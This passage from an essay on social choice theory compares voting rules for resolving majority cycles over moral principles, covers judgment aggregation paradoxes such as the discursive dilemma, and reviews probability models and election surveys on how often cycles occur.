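With three options and no equal majorities, these rules always pick the same winner, because a cycle of three has only one smallest majority. With four options, they can pick different winners. Harrison-Trainor gives an example in which A beats B by 7 votes, B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 11, while all three beat D by 5 or fewer. Minimax elects D, which loses to every other option, because its defeats are all narrow. Ranked pairs drops the majority for A over B, the smallest in the cycle, and elects B.

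These rules overrule the smallest majority because one majority has to be overruled, and it is better to overrule 60 people than 65 or 75. This sensibly limits the number of people overruled, but the size of a majority is a poor guide to how serious its complaint is. The 60 who prefer a lottery to treating the worst-off first may include the patients with the most to lose.

### An estimate of the true ranking

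In 1959 John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that agrees with as many of people's pairwise comparisons as possible. The panel's 100 people each make three comparisons, 300 in all. The ranking ABC agrees with the 65 who put A over B, the 75 who put B over C and the 40 who put A over C, a total of 180 comparisons.

| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| ABC | 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 |
| BCA | 75 + 60 + 35 = 170 |
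| CAB | 60 + 65 + 25 = 150 |
| BAC | 35 + 40 + 75 = 150 |
| ACB | 40 + 25 + 65 = 130 |
| CBA | 25 + 35 + 60 = 120 |

So ABC is Kemeny's ranking, and A wins. The economist Peyton Young connected this rule with Condorcet's belief that voters are trying to discover what is best and sometimes make mistakes. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, supposes that there is a true ranking and that each person gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. He also supposes that all these judgments are independent. If the true ranking is ABC, the probability of the panel's votes is proportional to

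p¹⁸⁰ (1 − p)¹²⁰

whereas if the true ranking is BCA it is proportional to

p¹⁷⁰ (1 − p)¹³⁰.

Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))¹⁰. If people are right 60 per cent of the time, the votes are about 58 times as probable under ABC as under BCA, but if they are right 51 per cent of the time, only about 1.5 times. Either way, the ranking with the most agreements is the most likely. The cycle comes from voters' mistakes, and the weakest majority is the most likely to be wrong.

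Even so, the most likely ranking may not begin with the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, as it does for the panel when its members are poor judges. Suppose all six rankings were equally probable before the vote. A is best if the truth is ABC or ACB, which have 180 and 130 agreements. B is best if the truth is BCA or BAC, which have 170 and 150. When people do barely better than chance, B is more likely to be best because its total of 320 is higher than A's 310. Above a reliability of about 50.5 per cent, A is more likely to be best because the single best-supported ranking, ABC, counts for more. So even if moral questions have right answers, choosing between A and B may require knowing how good people are at finding them.

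Kemeny's rule has a second justification, which does not assume that a true ranking exists. Kemeny measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The total distance from ABC to the panel members' rankings is 120, lower than for any other ranking, so ABC is a kind of median opinion. Young considers this the better justification when people differ over values and have made no errors of judgment.

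### A tie settled by chance

If two options each have 50 votes, a coin toss is an acceptable way to choose. A maximal lottery extends this idea to cycles. It gives each option a probability of being chosen, set so that no single option or other lottery beats it by an expected majority.

Let a, b and c be the chances of adopting the three principles. Someone who proposes A in place of the lottery wins by 30 votes if the draw would have given B and loses by 20 if it would have given C. The expected majorities for replacing the lottery with each principle are:

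- A: 30b − 20c
- B: 50c − 30a
- C: 20a − 50b

All three are zero when a is 50 per cent, b is 20 per cent and c is 30 per cent. Each option's chance is proportional to the majority between the other two, so B, the Borda winner, has the smallest chance. The mathematics is the same as in a game like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, where the best strategy is to choose moves at random in the right proportions.

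A maximal lottery chooses the Condorcet winner with certainty when there is one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the rule therefore uses chance only when there is no such winner. They accept that choosing an American president this way would be highly controversial, but think it suits a small group that repeatedly votes on where to meet. The lottery's percentages can also be shares of something divisible. For example, the hospital could give out half its doses by principle A, a fifth by B and the rest by C.

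A division of this kind gives every group something, and the hospital doesn't have to claim that one option in the cycle is best. Still, a patient who would have received a dose under one principle may object that the hospital chose between moral reasons at random. If one of the principles is right, the hospital will also act on a wrong one at least half the time.

### Adding, removing and copying options

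C finished last in the panel's Borda count. But if the hospital finds that lotteries are illegal and removes C, the winner changes from B to A, which beats B by 65 to 35.

Near-copies have a larger effect. Suppose someone proposes another version of A that measures how badly off patients were over the past year instead of how badly off they are today, and everyone ranks it just below A. With four options, a first place is worth three points. Suppose instead that someone proposes two extra versions of C, in which outside bodies run the lottery, and everyone ranks them just below the original. With five options, a first place is worth four points.

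| Options on the ballot | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 65 | 35 | – | A |
| A, B and C | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| With one near-copy of A | 205 | 145 | 145 | A |
| With two near-copies of C | 185 | 260 | 285 | C |

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore make any of the three principles win, without changing anyone's opinion of A, B or C. In an example from Young, political strategists add three weak options to the original three, which exactly reverses the Borda order of the original three. The problem is worse for moral principles than for candidates because principles are harder to count. "Save the most years of life" could be one principle or several, depending on whether we separate the versions that adjust for quality of life or discount distant years.

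This also weakens Maskin's argument about strength of preference. Putting two more lotteries between B and A on someone's list does not make them care more about the difference between B and A.

Kemeny's rule fails a similar test. Adding a single near-copy of C to the ballot changes the winner from A to B, because the ranking that starts with A and B has 395 agreements, while the ranking that starts with B and ends with A has 405. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are immune to such copies. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows that ranked pairs and instant runoff, but not the Schulze method, have a stronger form of this immunity, which depends on counting in rounds. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), the Schulze method and ranked pairs are the only well-established rules that combine immunity to copies with monotonicity, meaning that extra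 support never hurts an option.

Under all of these rules, the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. If the hospital removes B, C beats A by 60 to 40, so every rule that chose A now chooses C. Young proves that under Kemeny's rule, removing options from the top or bottom of the collective ranking leaves the order of the rest unchanged, a limited guarantee he calls local independence. It does not apply to removing B, which is in the middle of the panel's ranking, ABC.

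Maximal lotteries handle near-copies of an option better. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) consider two requirements. Near-copies of one option should not affect the chances of the others, and if two separate groups would accept the same result, the combined group should accept it too. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, no rule without an element of chance meets both. Maximal lotteries do, and they are the only rule that does if the first requirement also fixes how near-copies divide their chances among themselves.

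### Voting strategically

So far everyone on the panel has reported their ranking honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable rule can guarantee that honesty is always in a person's interest. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, either one person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite of the options that can win, or in some profile somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

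The panel's rankings are one such profile under the Borda count. The 25 people who rank the principles CAB get B, their last choice. If they report ACB instead, A has 130 points, B has 110 and C has 60, so they get A, their second choice. A would still win if only six of them did this. Maskin cites a finding that nobody can manipulate the Borda count when people may submit only the panel's three rankings, but it doesn't rule out this manipulation because ACB isn't one of the three.

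The 40 people who rank the principles ABC could also help A by moving B to last place. If 10 of them do this, A wins with 105 points to B's 100 and C's 95. If all 40 do it, their last choice, C, wins with 125 points.

The 35 people who rank the principles BCA have a reason to misreport under the rules that choose A. If they report CBA, C has 60 first choices, and plurality, instant runoff, ranked pairs, Schulze, minimax and Kemeny all choose C, which this group prefers to A. Under the maximal lottery, the same misreport makes C certain. The group loses its 20 per cent chance of B but avoids a 50 per cent chance of A, which is worthwhile unless they consider C hardly better than A.

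Strategic voters can also create a cycle where none existed. Accurate Democracy's *Voting Cycles*, a page from a site that promotes voting reform, describes a council of seven in which one member strategically ranks the compromise option below an option from the opposing side. The compromise would otherwise have beaten every other option, but this vote creates a cycle of three options, each beating the next by four votes to three. When voters have something to gain by misreporting their preferences, a cycle on the ballots is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in their values.

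One way to remove the temptation to misreport preferences is to draw a person at random and adopt their first choice, which would give the three principles chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Brandl and colleagues describe a corollary of Gibbard's later work: if a rule that uses chance never rewards misreporting and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other, it must choose in this way, though perhaps with unequal odds for different people. However, this method leaves almost every decision to chance, including those with a clear Condorcet winner.

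### Which reading suits moral disagreement

Treating a cycle as noise makes most sense when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Young illustrated Condorcet's method with a cycle among sixty voters judging which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar: hiring more police, longer prison sentences or training for ex-convicts. Some of the hospital's disagreement may be like this. If people prefer B because they overestimate how many years it would save, better figures might correct that factual mistake.

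However, the panel looks much more like three groups with different moral priorities than like people making errors about a single true ranking. Suppose the true ranking is ABC, people are right about each pair 60 per cent of the time, and we count only those whose answers form a consistent ranking. Among 100 such people, we would expect about 19 to report ACB and 19 to report BAC, which each get one pair wrong, but only about 13 to report BCA and 13 to report CAB, which each get two pairs wrong. In the actual panel, nobody reports ACB or BAC, and 60 people report BCA or CAB.

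The noise reading would also require us to give better judges more weight. Young describes a central bank where two members have been right about inflation 90 per cent of the time and the other three 60 per cent. Each of the first two should have about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others. An ethics panel has no equivalent of the inflation figures, so its members would have to agree on which moral judgments were right before they could find out who was good at making them.

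If the disagreement is about values, a compromise or a tie is a better description. The tie assumes less, because Kemeny's compromise, a median ranking, treats every pairwise disagreement as equally important. But someone who thinks B is seriously wrong will not see either result as fair to the patients. The Borda count would be more attractive if places in a ranking reliably measured strength of conviction, but adding near-copies of an option can easily change those places when no one's convictions have changed.

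A single person who is unsure which moral theory is right can face the same choice of rule. Suppose a doctor has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that ranks the principles ABC, 35 per cent in one that ranks them BCA and 25 per cent in one that ranks them CAB. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends the Borda count for such cases, in which the theories supply only rankings. He gives his main reason in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, which is that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the recommended ranking worse by that theory's own standards, and few other voting rules guarantee this. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda count can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously.

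The panel can't resolve the cycle by voting on which rule to use. Once people know which option each rule selects, 65 of them prefer ranked pairs, which selects A, to the Borda count, which selects B. A third rule, voting on A against B and then on the winner against C, selects C. On the panel, 75 people prefer the Borda count to this third rule, and 60 prefer the third rule to ranked pairs, so the votes on the rules also form a cycle.

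The hospital could choose a rule before it collects the rankings, which would stop anyone from picking a rule because of the result it gives. But whoever chooses must still decide whether 35 people who rank B two places above A should outweigh 65 who rank A one place above B, and whether a majority of 60 should be overruled because two other majorities are larger. Both questions concern what people owe one another when they disagree, so choosing the rule is a moral choice.

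## Majorities that contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions

The hospital committee contradicted itself when it voted on three connected statements about one patient. Many moral views are also yes-or-no verdicts on logically connected statements. For instance, people may believe that a way of farming fish is wrong because they believe that fish feel pain. Social choice theorists use the term "judgment aggregation" for combining different people's verdicts on such statements.

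Suppose three councillors are deciding whether their town should allow a fish farm, and they vote on three statements:

| | These animals suffer | If they suffer, this way of farming is wrong | This way of farming is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Tom thinks the fish suffer, but he doesn't think their suffering is enough to condemn a source of cheap food. Ruth would condemn the farm if the fish suffered, but she thinks they feel nothing. Each councillor is consistent, yet the council accepts that the fish suffer and that their suffering would be enough to condemn the farm, and rejects the conclusion that the farm should be condemned.

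This result requires at least three statements, because any two majorities share at least one person, and if that person is consistent, the two verdicts can't contradict each other. On the council, someone holds each pair of verdicts, but nobody holds all three. Maya accepts both premises, Tom accepts the first and rejects the conclusion, and Ruth accepts the second and rejects the conclusion.

The contradiction also depends on Ruth having no other objection to the farm. If she thought it wrong because it pollutes the river, the conclusion would pass two to one and the council would be consistent. Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, make the same point about judges who have a separate reason to find a defendant liable.

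### From courts to a theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the problem in courts with several judges. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) describes a court that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and then apply the law.

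Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict between two ways of deciding a case the doctrinal paradox. They admitted to having "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" when it arises, according to *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010). *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds earlier versions of the paradox in work by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

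Philip Pettit generalised the problem in 2001 under the name "discursive dilemma". Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, explains that Pettit moved the emphasis from the conflict between two methods to the contradiction among all the statements the group accepts. This version does not require separating premises from a conclusion, which helps with moral views because people disagree about which moral statements are basic.

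List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. They assume that each person accepts every statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements they accept. They require the group's verdicts to meet the same standards, and they impose three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of consistent individual verdicts.
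- Anonymity: swapping people's verdicts among them makes no difference to the result.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it depends on this in the same way for every statement.

No rule for two or more people meets all these requirements. List and Pettit prove this with two statements and their conjunction, but the farming statements work equally well.

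Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two councillors accept that the animals suffer, two accept that the farming is wrong if they suffer, and two accept that the farming is not wrong. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or none.

- If the council accepts all three, it contradicts itself.
- If it accepts none, it must accept all three negations. In the logic that List and Pettit use, denying "if the animals suffer, the farming is wrong" means claiming that the animals suffer and the farming is not wrong. The council would then hold both that the animals suffer and that they don't.

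For a larger council with an odd number of members, we can add people in pairs. One member of each pair shares Tom's view. The other denies that the fish suffer but thinks the farm is wrong anyway, and so also accepts the conditional. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the statements still have equal support and the same argument applies. On a council with an even number of members, half can say that the fish suffer and half that they don't, and the rule must then accept both claims or neither.

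List and Pettit concede that systematicity is demanding. A council might reasonably require a larger majority to condemn a practice than to accept a factual claim. Later theorems therefore use a weaker condition called independence. The rule can then treat statements differently, but each verdict still depends only on the votes on that statement. Mongin sets out the main result, which is that if the statements have enough logical connections, the only rules that meet independence, respect unanimity and never reject a statement because it gained support are dictatorships.

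The three farming statements have too few connections for this stronger theorem, so a rule without a dictator exists for them. The rule requires unanimity to accept that the animals suffer, but it accepts each of the other two statements unless everyone rejects it. In the example, the council would conclude that the fish don't suffer and that farming them is wrong, though no councillor believes both.

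### How this relates to Arrow's theorem

We can restate a ranking as yes-or-no judgments on statements such as "A is better than B". The hospital committee, whose majorities formed a cycle, accepts that A is better than B and that B is better than C, but rejects that A is better than C. All its members accept that rankings are transitive, so the committee contradicts itself just as the council did. List and Pettit (2004) describe Condorcet's cycle as a version of the discursive dilemma.

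Arrow's theorem does not follow directly from their original one, however. Systematicity is stronger than the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and anonymity is stronger than the absence of a dictator, though their theorem does not require the rule to respect unanimity. But according to Mongin, later theorists derived Arrow's result from judgment aggregation.

Translating verdicts into rankings is harder. If we treat each councillor's whole position as an option, we know everyone's favourite but not how they rank the others. Suppose Maya and Tom both rank Ruth's position second. Ruth's position then beats each of the others by two votes to one. It is the Condorcet winner, so there is no cycle among the positions, even though the majorities on the three statements still contradict one another. List and Pettit give a similar case for judges, and another with a cycle but no contradiction.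 Evidence that cycles are rare would therefore not show that contradictory verdicts are rare.

### Premises or conclusion

If the council votes only on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it must condemn the farm. This gives the town reasons for its decision, and Mongin reports that legal writers are often more sympathetic to this method. But it can lead to a result that everyone opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each of these claims gets two votes out of three, but each employee rejects a different one. A vote on the premises would therefore commit them to a sacrifice that all three think is unjustified.

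If the council votes only on the conclusion, it allows the farm, even though most councillors believe that the fish suffer and most believe that such suffering would make the farm wrong. *More votes, more irrationality* (2019) defends this method against a large body of scholarship. The result reflects the councillors' final judgments, but the council has no agreed reason for its decision. The decision will therefore give it little guidance when someone later proposes a rule about how the farm may kill its fish.

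The council could instead vote on the statements in a fixed order of priority, accepting each majority verdict unless earlier verdicts have already settled the matter. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of the votes | Do they suffer? | Wrong if they suffer? | Is the farming wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering, principle, farming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suffering, farming, principle | Yes | No | No |
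| Principle, farming, suffering | No | Yes | No |

The rows are the positions of Maya, Tom and Ruth, and in each row the council overrules the majority on the last statement. In the third row, it concludes that fish feel nothing because its members would otherwise have to condemn the farm, which is a very bad reason for a conclusion about biology.

Sometimes the order in which questions come up is accidental. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. By then, the earlier majorities may have already decided the question.

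Courts have some guidance about which questions to settle first, because the law specifies which issues determine liability. No comparable rule sets the order for moral questions. Someone certain that ordinary fishing is acceptable may treat that as a premise and reject any principle that condemns it, while someone else may start from the principle and give up fishing.

### The nearest consistent verdicts

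Another approach is to choose the consistent set of verdicts that disagrees with people's individual verdicts as few times as possible. Mongin points to a large computer science literature on "belief merging", in which researchers relax the theorem's conditions to find usable rules. Minimising disagreement is a natural way to do this. On the council it produces a three-way tie, because any two councillors disagree on two statements. A larger panel can break the tie. Suppose 25 people share Maya's position, 40 share Tom's and 35 share Ruth's.

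The panel accepts by 65 to 35 that the fish suffer, accepts the principle by 60 to 40, and rejects the conclusion by 75 to 25. Maya's position disagrees with 150 individual verdicts, Tom's with 120 and Ruth's with 130, so the panel adopts Tom's, the consistent position with the fewest disagreements. Tom's position allows the farm on the grounds that the suffering of fish does not make it wrong. A vote on the conclusion alone would also allow the farm, but without giving a reason, and a vote on the premises would condemn it.

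This is the same idea as Kemeny's rule for rankings, and it has a similar weakness. If the organisers list the principle twice in different words, the totals become 190 for Maya's position, 180 for Tom's and 170 for Ruth's, so the panel now decides that fish don't suffer, although nobody has changed their mind about that.

A supermajority rule can avoid contradictions by leaving more questions undecided. List and Pettit show that requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, which rules out cycles among k options, also rules out contradictions among k statements. With three statements, the requirement is more than two-thirds, so the panel would say that the farm isn't wrong but take no position on the premises, and the council would take no position on any of the statements.

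No remedy is necessary if people's views fit together well enough. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a condition called unidimensional alignment, which resembles single-peakedness. It holds if we can line people up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every statement, and that person's views are consistent. The councillors can't line up this way because each of them is alone on one statement and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

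The council could also try to find out whether fish suffer. If they do, Ruth's own principle commits her to condemning the farm, and she and Maya form a majority. If they don't, Maya loses her reason for condemning it. Either answer removes the contradiction, so I think a group should look for factual disagreements like this one before choosing a voting procedure. Settling the facts will not help when people disagree about two moral premises.

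### Who can exploit the choice

Bonnefon (2011) warns in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* that whoever decides whether a group votes on the premises or the conclusion can choose the result. Voters can exploit the procedure too. If the council votes on the premises, Tom can save the farm by pretending to believe that fish don't suffer. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the council records that fish don't suffer, which most of its members think is false. Tom gains nothing by lying if the council votes only on the conclusion.

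Judges may gain a similar advantage by keeping quiet. Friedman and Weymark describe legal scholars Post and Salop's analysis of a 1989 United States Supreme Court case, *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance*. The written opinions contain no doctrinal paradox. But Post and Salop argue that one would have appeared if Justice Scalia had stated his likely view on an issue he left out, and that discussing it privately might have led other justices to reverse the result.

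Kornhauser and Sager propose a "metavote", in which the judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on the method. They want judges to consider, for instance, whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. On the council, Tom and Ruth want to allow the farm and can see that a vote on the conclusion would allow it. If they vote for the method that gives the result they want, the metavote only repeats the vote on the conclusion. As with voting rules, the remedy is to choose the method in advance.

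### Which procedure people prefer

*How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, reports an experiment in which 1,092 participants imagined seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new post. In one version, the post required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants saw two procedures side by side, one using majority votes on each requirement and the other a majority vote on the final decision, and rated which they agreed with more.

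Between 35 and 52 per cent strictly preferred voting on the separate criteria, depending on the version of the story. Participants generally found a vote on the whole profile simpler, and perceived simplicity had by far the largest effect on their preference. When everybody wanted the post, about half favoured separate votes, which would give her the job. When nobody wanted it, 35 to 42 per cent did. Participants also liked separate votes slightly more when the two criteria seldom go together, as with youth and long management experience.

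In later experiments described in Bonnefon's 2011 review, the same participants preferred different procedures when the labels changed. They preferred separate votes for deciding whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", but a single vote for deciding whether the employee was "incompetent" and "unmotivated", although the pattern of verdicts was the same. Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure that best avoids the mistake they fear most. Some participants may instead have misunderstood the choice, since he noticed while preparing materials that many people could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly. None of these experiments asked about moral principles, and the participants were judging other people's votes.

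### How often it happens

Most of the evidence on how often majorities contradict themselves comes from courts. The legal scholar David Cohen searched the Supreme Court's decisions before 2010 and found eleven cases in which a majority thought a precedent was good law, a majority thought it applied, and a majority still declined to follow it. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation*, which concerned whether taxpayers could challenge certain government spending in court, seven of the nine justices accepted the precedent and six thought it applied, but five refused to let the challenge proceed. Friedman and Weymark looked for the same pattern in rulings from 2010 to 2018. Only nineteen cases had the kind of split that could produce it, and they found one plausible instance, which depends on how one reads a single justice's opinion.

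These counts are hard to interpret. Justices vote on the outcome and need not state a view on every issue, so some contradictions may not appear in the record. But the Supreme Court mostly chooses its own cases and tends to take difficult ones, so ordinary courts may have fewer contradictions. France's Constitutional Council releases the minutes of its deliberations after 25 years, and these better show what its members thought. In *Does doctrinal paradox matter?*, Mongin and Ferey (2023) examined the Council's record and confirmed that the paradox occurs in practice, though this doesn't tell us how often.

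Probability models can put the chance of a paradox almost anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, depending on the assumed distribution of verdicts. Bonnefon's review describes a model of List's in which people judge two premises independently of one another. If all four combinations of verdicts are equally likely, the chance of a paradox approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. Each premise has about an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the people accept both, so the conclusion loses. If hardly anyone rejects both premises and the other three combinations are equally common, each premise gets about two-thirds of the votes and the conclusion about one-third, so a paradox becomes almost certain. If most people accept both premises, a paradox almost never happens. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) identified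 no earlier work on likelihood besides List's and called it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

A survey could measure this directly by asking a large sample of people the three farming questions and checking whether majorities accept both premises but reject the conclusion. Contradictory majorities are less well measured than cycles because researchers looking for cycles have had many election surveys to work with, while there seems to be no comparable collection of answers to logically connected moral questions.

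## How often cycles occur: probability models and election surveys

Researchers can estimate how often majorities cycle by assuming a probability for each ranking and calculating the result, or by collecting real rankings and counting the cycles. The simplest assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the other voters.

Three options have six possible rankings, so a committee of three has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if one member ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. There are six ways to assign those rankings to the three members. The opposite cycle needs the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, which adds six profiles. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6 per cent.

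The chance is higher in a large group. Under impartial culture, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. If those results were independent, A would win both votes a quarter of the time, and so would B and C, which would leave a 25 per cent chance of a cycle. But the results tend to go together. Three rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and two of the three also put A above C. The margins of the two votes therefore have a correlation of 1/3, and a standard formula for normally distributed quantities gives the chance that A wins both:

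1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304

Each of the three options has about a 30.4 per cent chance of being the Condorcet winner, so there is a winner about 91.2 per cent of the time and a cycle about 8.8 per cent. In another artificial model, where every division of the group among the six rankings is equally likely, a cycle occurs 6.25 per cent of the time.

More options make a Condorcet winner less likely. With four options, a Condorcet winner has to win three pairwise votes, and the same method gives a 17.5 per cent chance that no option wins all three. With seven, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is at most 37 per cent, according to a 1973 calculation by Peter Fishburn that Brandl and colleagues cite. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of options.

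If the number of voters stays fixed while the number of options grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (Pittel, 2025) summarises the known rates. For three voters and a large number of options n, the chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the options about halves it.

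*On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann 2022) shows that a Condorcet winner can be much less likely than under impartial culture, which some researchers have treated as the worst case. Suppose each person has a one-third chance of holding each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Three people then form a cycle in 6 of 27 profiles, or 22 per cent. A large group would split into nearly equal thirds, making a cycle almost certain.

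### Large groups with real majorities

Impartial culture's figures for cycles do not fall as groups grow because the model assumes a population that is exactly tied on every pair of options. A sample with an odd number of people can't be tied, so chance gives one option in each pair a majority, however large the sample is. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) argue in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* that this makes the model a poor guide to real groups.

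Suppose we change the probabilities slightly, so that 20 per cent of the population hold the ranking ABC and 16 per cent hold each of the other five. Now 52 per cent prefer A to B, 52 per cent B to C, and 52 per cent A to C. In a sample of 101 people, at least one of these majorities will often be reversed, and a cycle is still quite possible. But in a sample of 10,001 people, 52 per cent is four standard errors above half. Any particular majority is reversed in about three samples in 100,000, and a cycle requires at least one reversal.

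However, if a small change in the other direction makes ABC, BCA and CAB each slightly more common than the other three rankings, the population itself has a cycle, and a larger sample is more likely to show it. Increasing the sample size removes only the cycles that arise by chance. Whether a large society's values form a cycle therefore depends on how common each ranking actually is among its members, and we cannot learn that by calculation.

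Regenwetter and colleagues examined real preferences in eight national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France, each covering three main parties or candidates. All eight had a consistent majority order. The researchers then drew 10,000 random samples at each of many sizes, from two people to 10,000, to see how often majority preferences would cycle in smaller groups of the same voters. For the American election of 1996, about 3 per cent of five-person samples had a cycle or a similar inconsistency. The figure was below 1 per cent for samples of twenty and essentially zero for samples of fifty.

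Small samples were much more likely to give a consistent but wrong answer than to produce a cycle. In the German survey of 1976, the Social Democrats narrowly beat the Christian Democrats, and both beat the Free Democrats, though only 8 per cent of respondents ranked the parties in that order. Random samples of 2,000 people practically never produced a cycle, but about 19 per cent of them failed to find the correct winner. So if a health service asks a random panel about its values, a consistent majority order does not guarantee that the panel represents the public correctly.

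Spatial models describe preferences more realistically than impartial culture does. Each person's favourite position is a point on a line or plane, or in a higher-dimensional space, and the person ranks the options by how close they are to that point. Brandl and colleagues report that in a simulation of this kind with fifteen voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with fifty.

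Larger electorates have cycles less often in these models too. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) describes how Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann fitted a spatial model to real rankings and simulated a million elections for each size of electorate. With 1,000 voters, 0.53 per cent of the elections had a cycle, and the rate fell towards zero as the electorate grew. This is partly because the model assumes that people's favourite positions follow a normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric about a single centre, so in a large electorate the option nearest the centre wins. A population divided into three camps might have no such centre.

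### What the early studies found

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, so researchers need ranked ballots or surveys to check for a cycle. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the studies that had obtained such data since 1955. They covered 265 elections, of which 25, or 9.4 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled, which Barbaro and Kurella attribute largely to a lack of reliable data.

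The figure of 9.4 per cent is close to the 8.8 per cent that impartial culture gives, but it isn't good evidence for that model. The elections had different numbers of options, and almost all the studies covered only a few elections each. Researchers are also more likely to write about an election with a cycle than about one without, so the true rate is probably lower.

Other reviewers were more confident that cycles are uncommon. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley summarised 37 studies in 2011 and thought cycles were probably not widespread. Gehrlein's *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006) had reached a similar conclusion, but noted that cycles had clearly occurred in some real elections, usually those with many candidates. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (Regenwetter and Grofman 1998) reconstructed voters' preferences in seven elections and found a consistent majority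 order in six.

### The survey of 253 elections

Barbaro and Kurella's study, which *Public Choice* accepted in November 2025, is a much larger test. It uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme whose members ask voters in different countries the same questions after national elections. The surveys cover 424,413 respondents and 253 elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021.

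Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last. They then counted how many people preferred each party to each of the others.

A survey might show a cycle that does not exist in the electorate, or miss one that does. To measure this uncertainty, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey. Each new sample was the same size as the original, but some respondents appeared more than once and others not at all.

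| | Parliamentary elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| Elections studied | 212 | 41 |
| Elections with a cycle and no Condorcet winner | 0 | 1 |
| Elections with no such cycle in any of the 10,000 new samples | 198 | 34 |

The one case was Peru's presidential election of 2011, and even there about 74 per cent of the new samples had no cycle. The cycle disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to types of voters whom the survey had under-represented. With these weights, none of the 10,000 new samples had a cycle, and the former president Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of them.

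Weights were available for only some of the elections, and weighting did not always remove cycles. With weighting, Croatia's 2007 election had cycles in 11.4 per cent of the new samples. Iceland's 2003 election had cycles in about 11 per cent of the unweighted samples, partly because many respondents had given several parties the same rating. The researchers broke these ties by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which reduced Iceland's figure to 2 per cent. Only four of the 253 elections had cycles in more than 5 per cent of these altered data sets.

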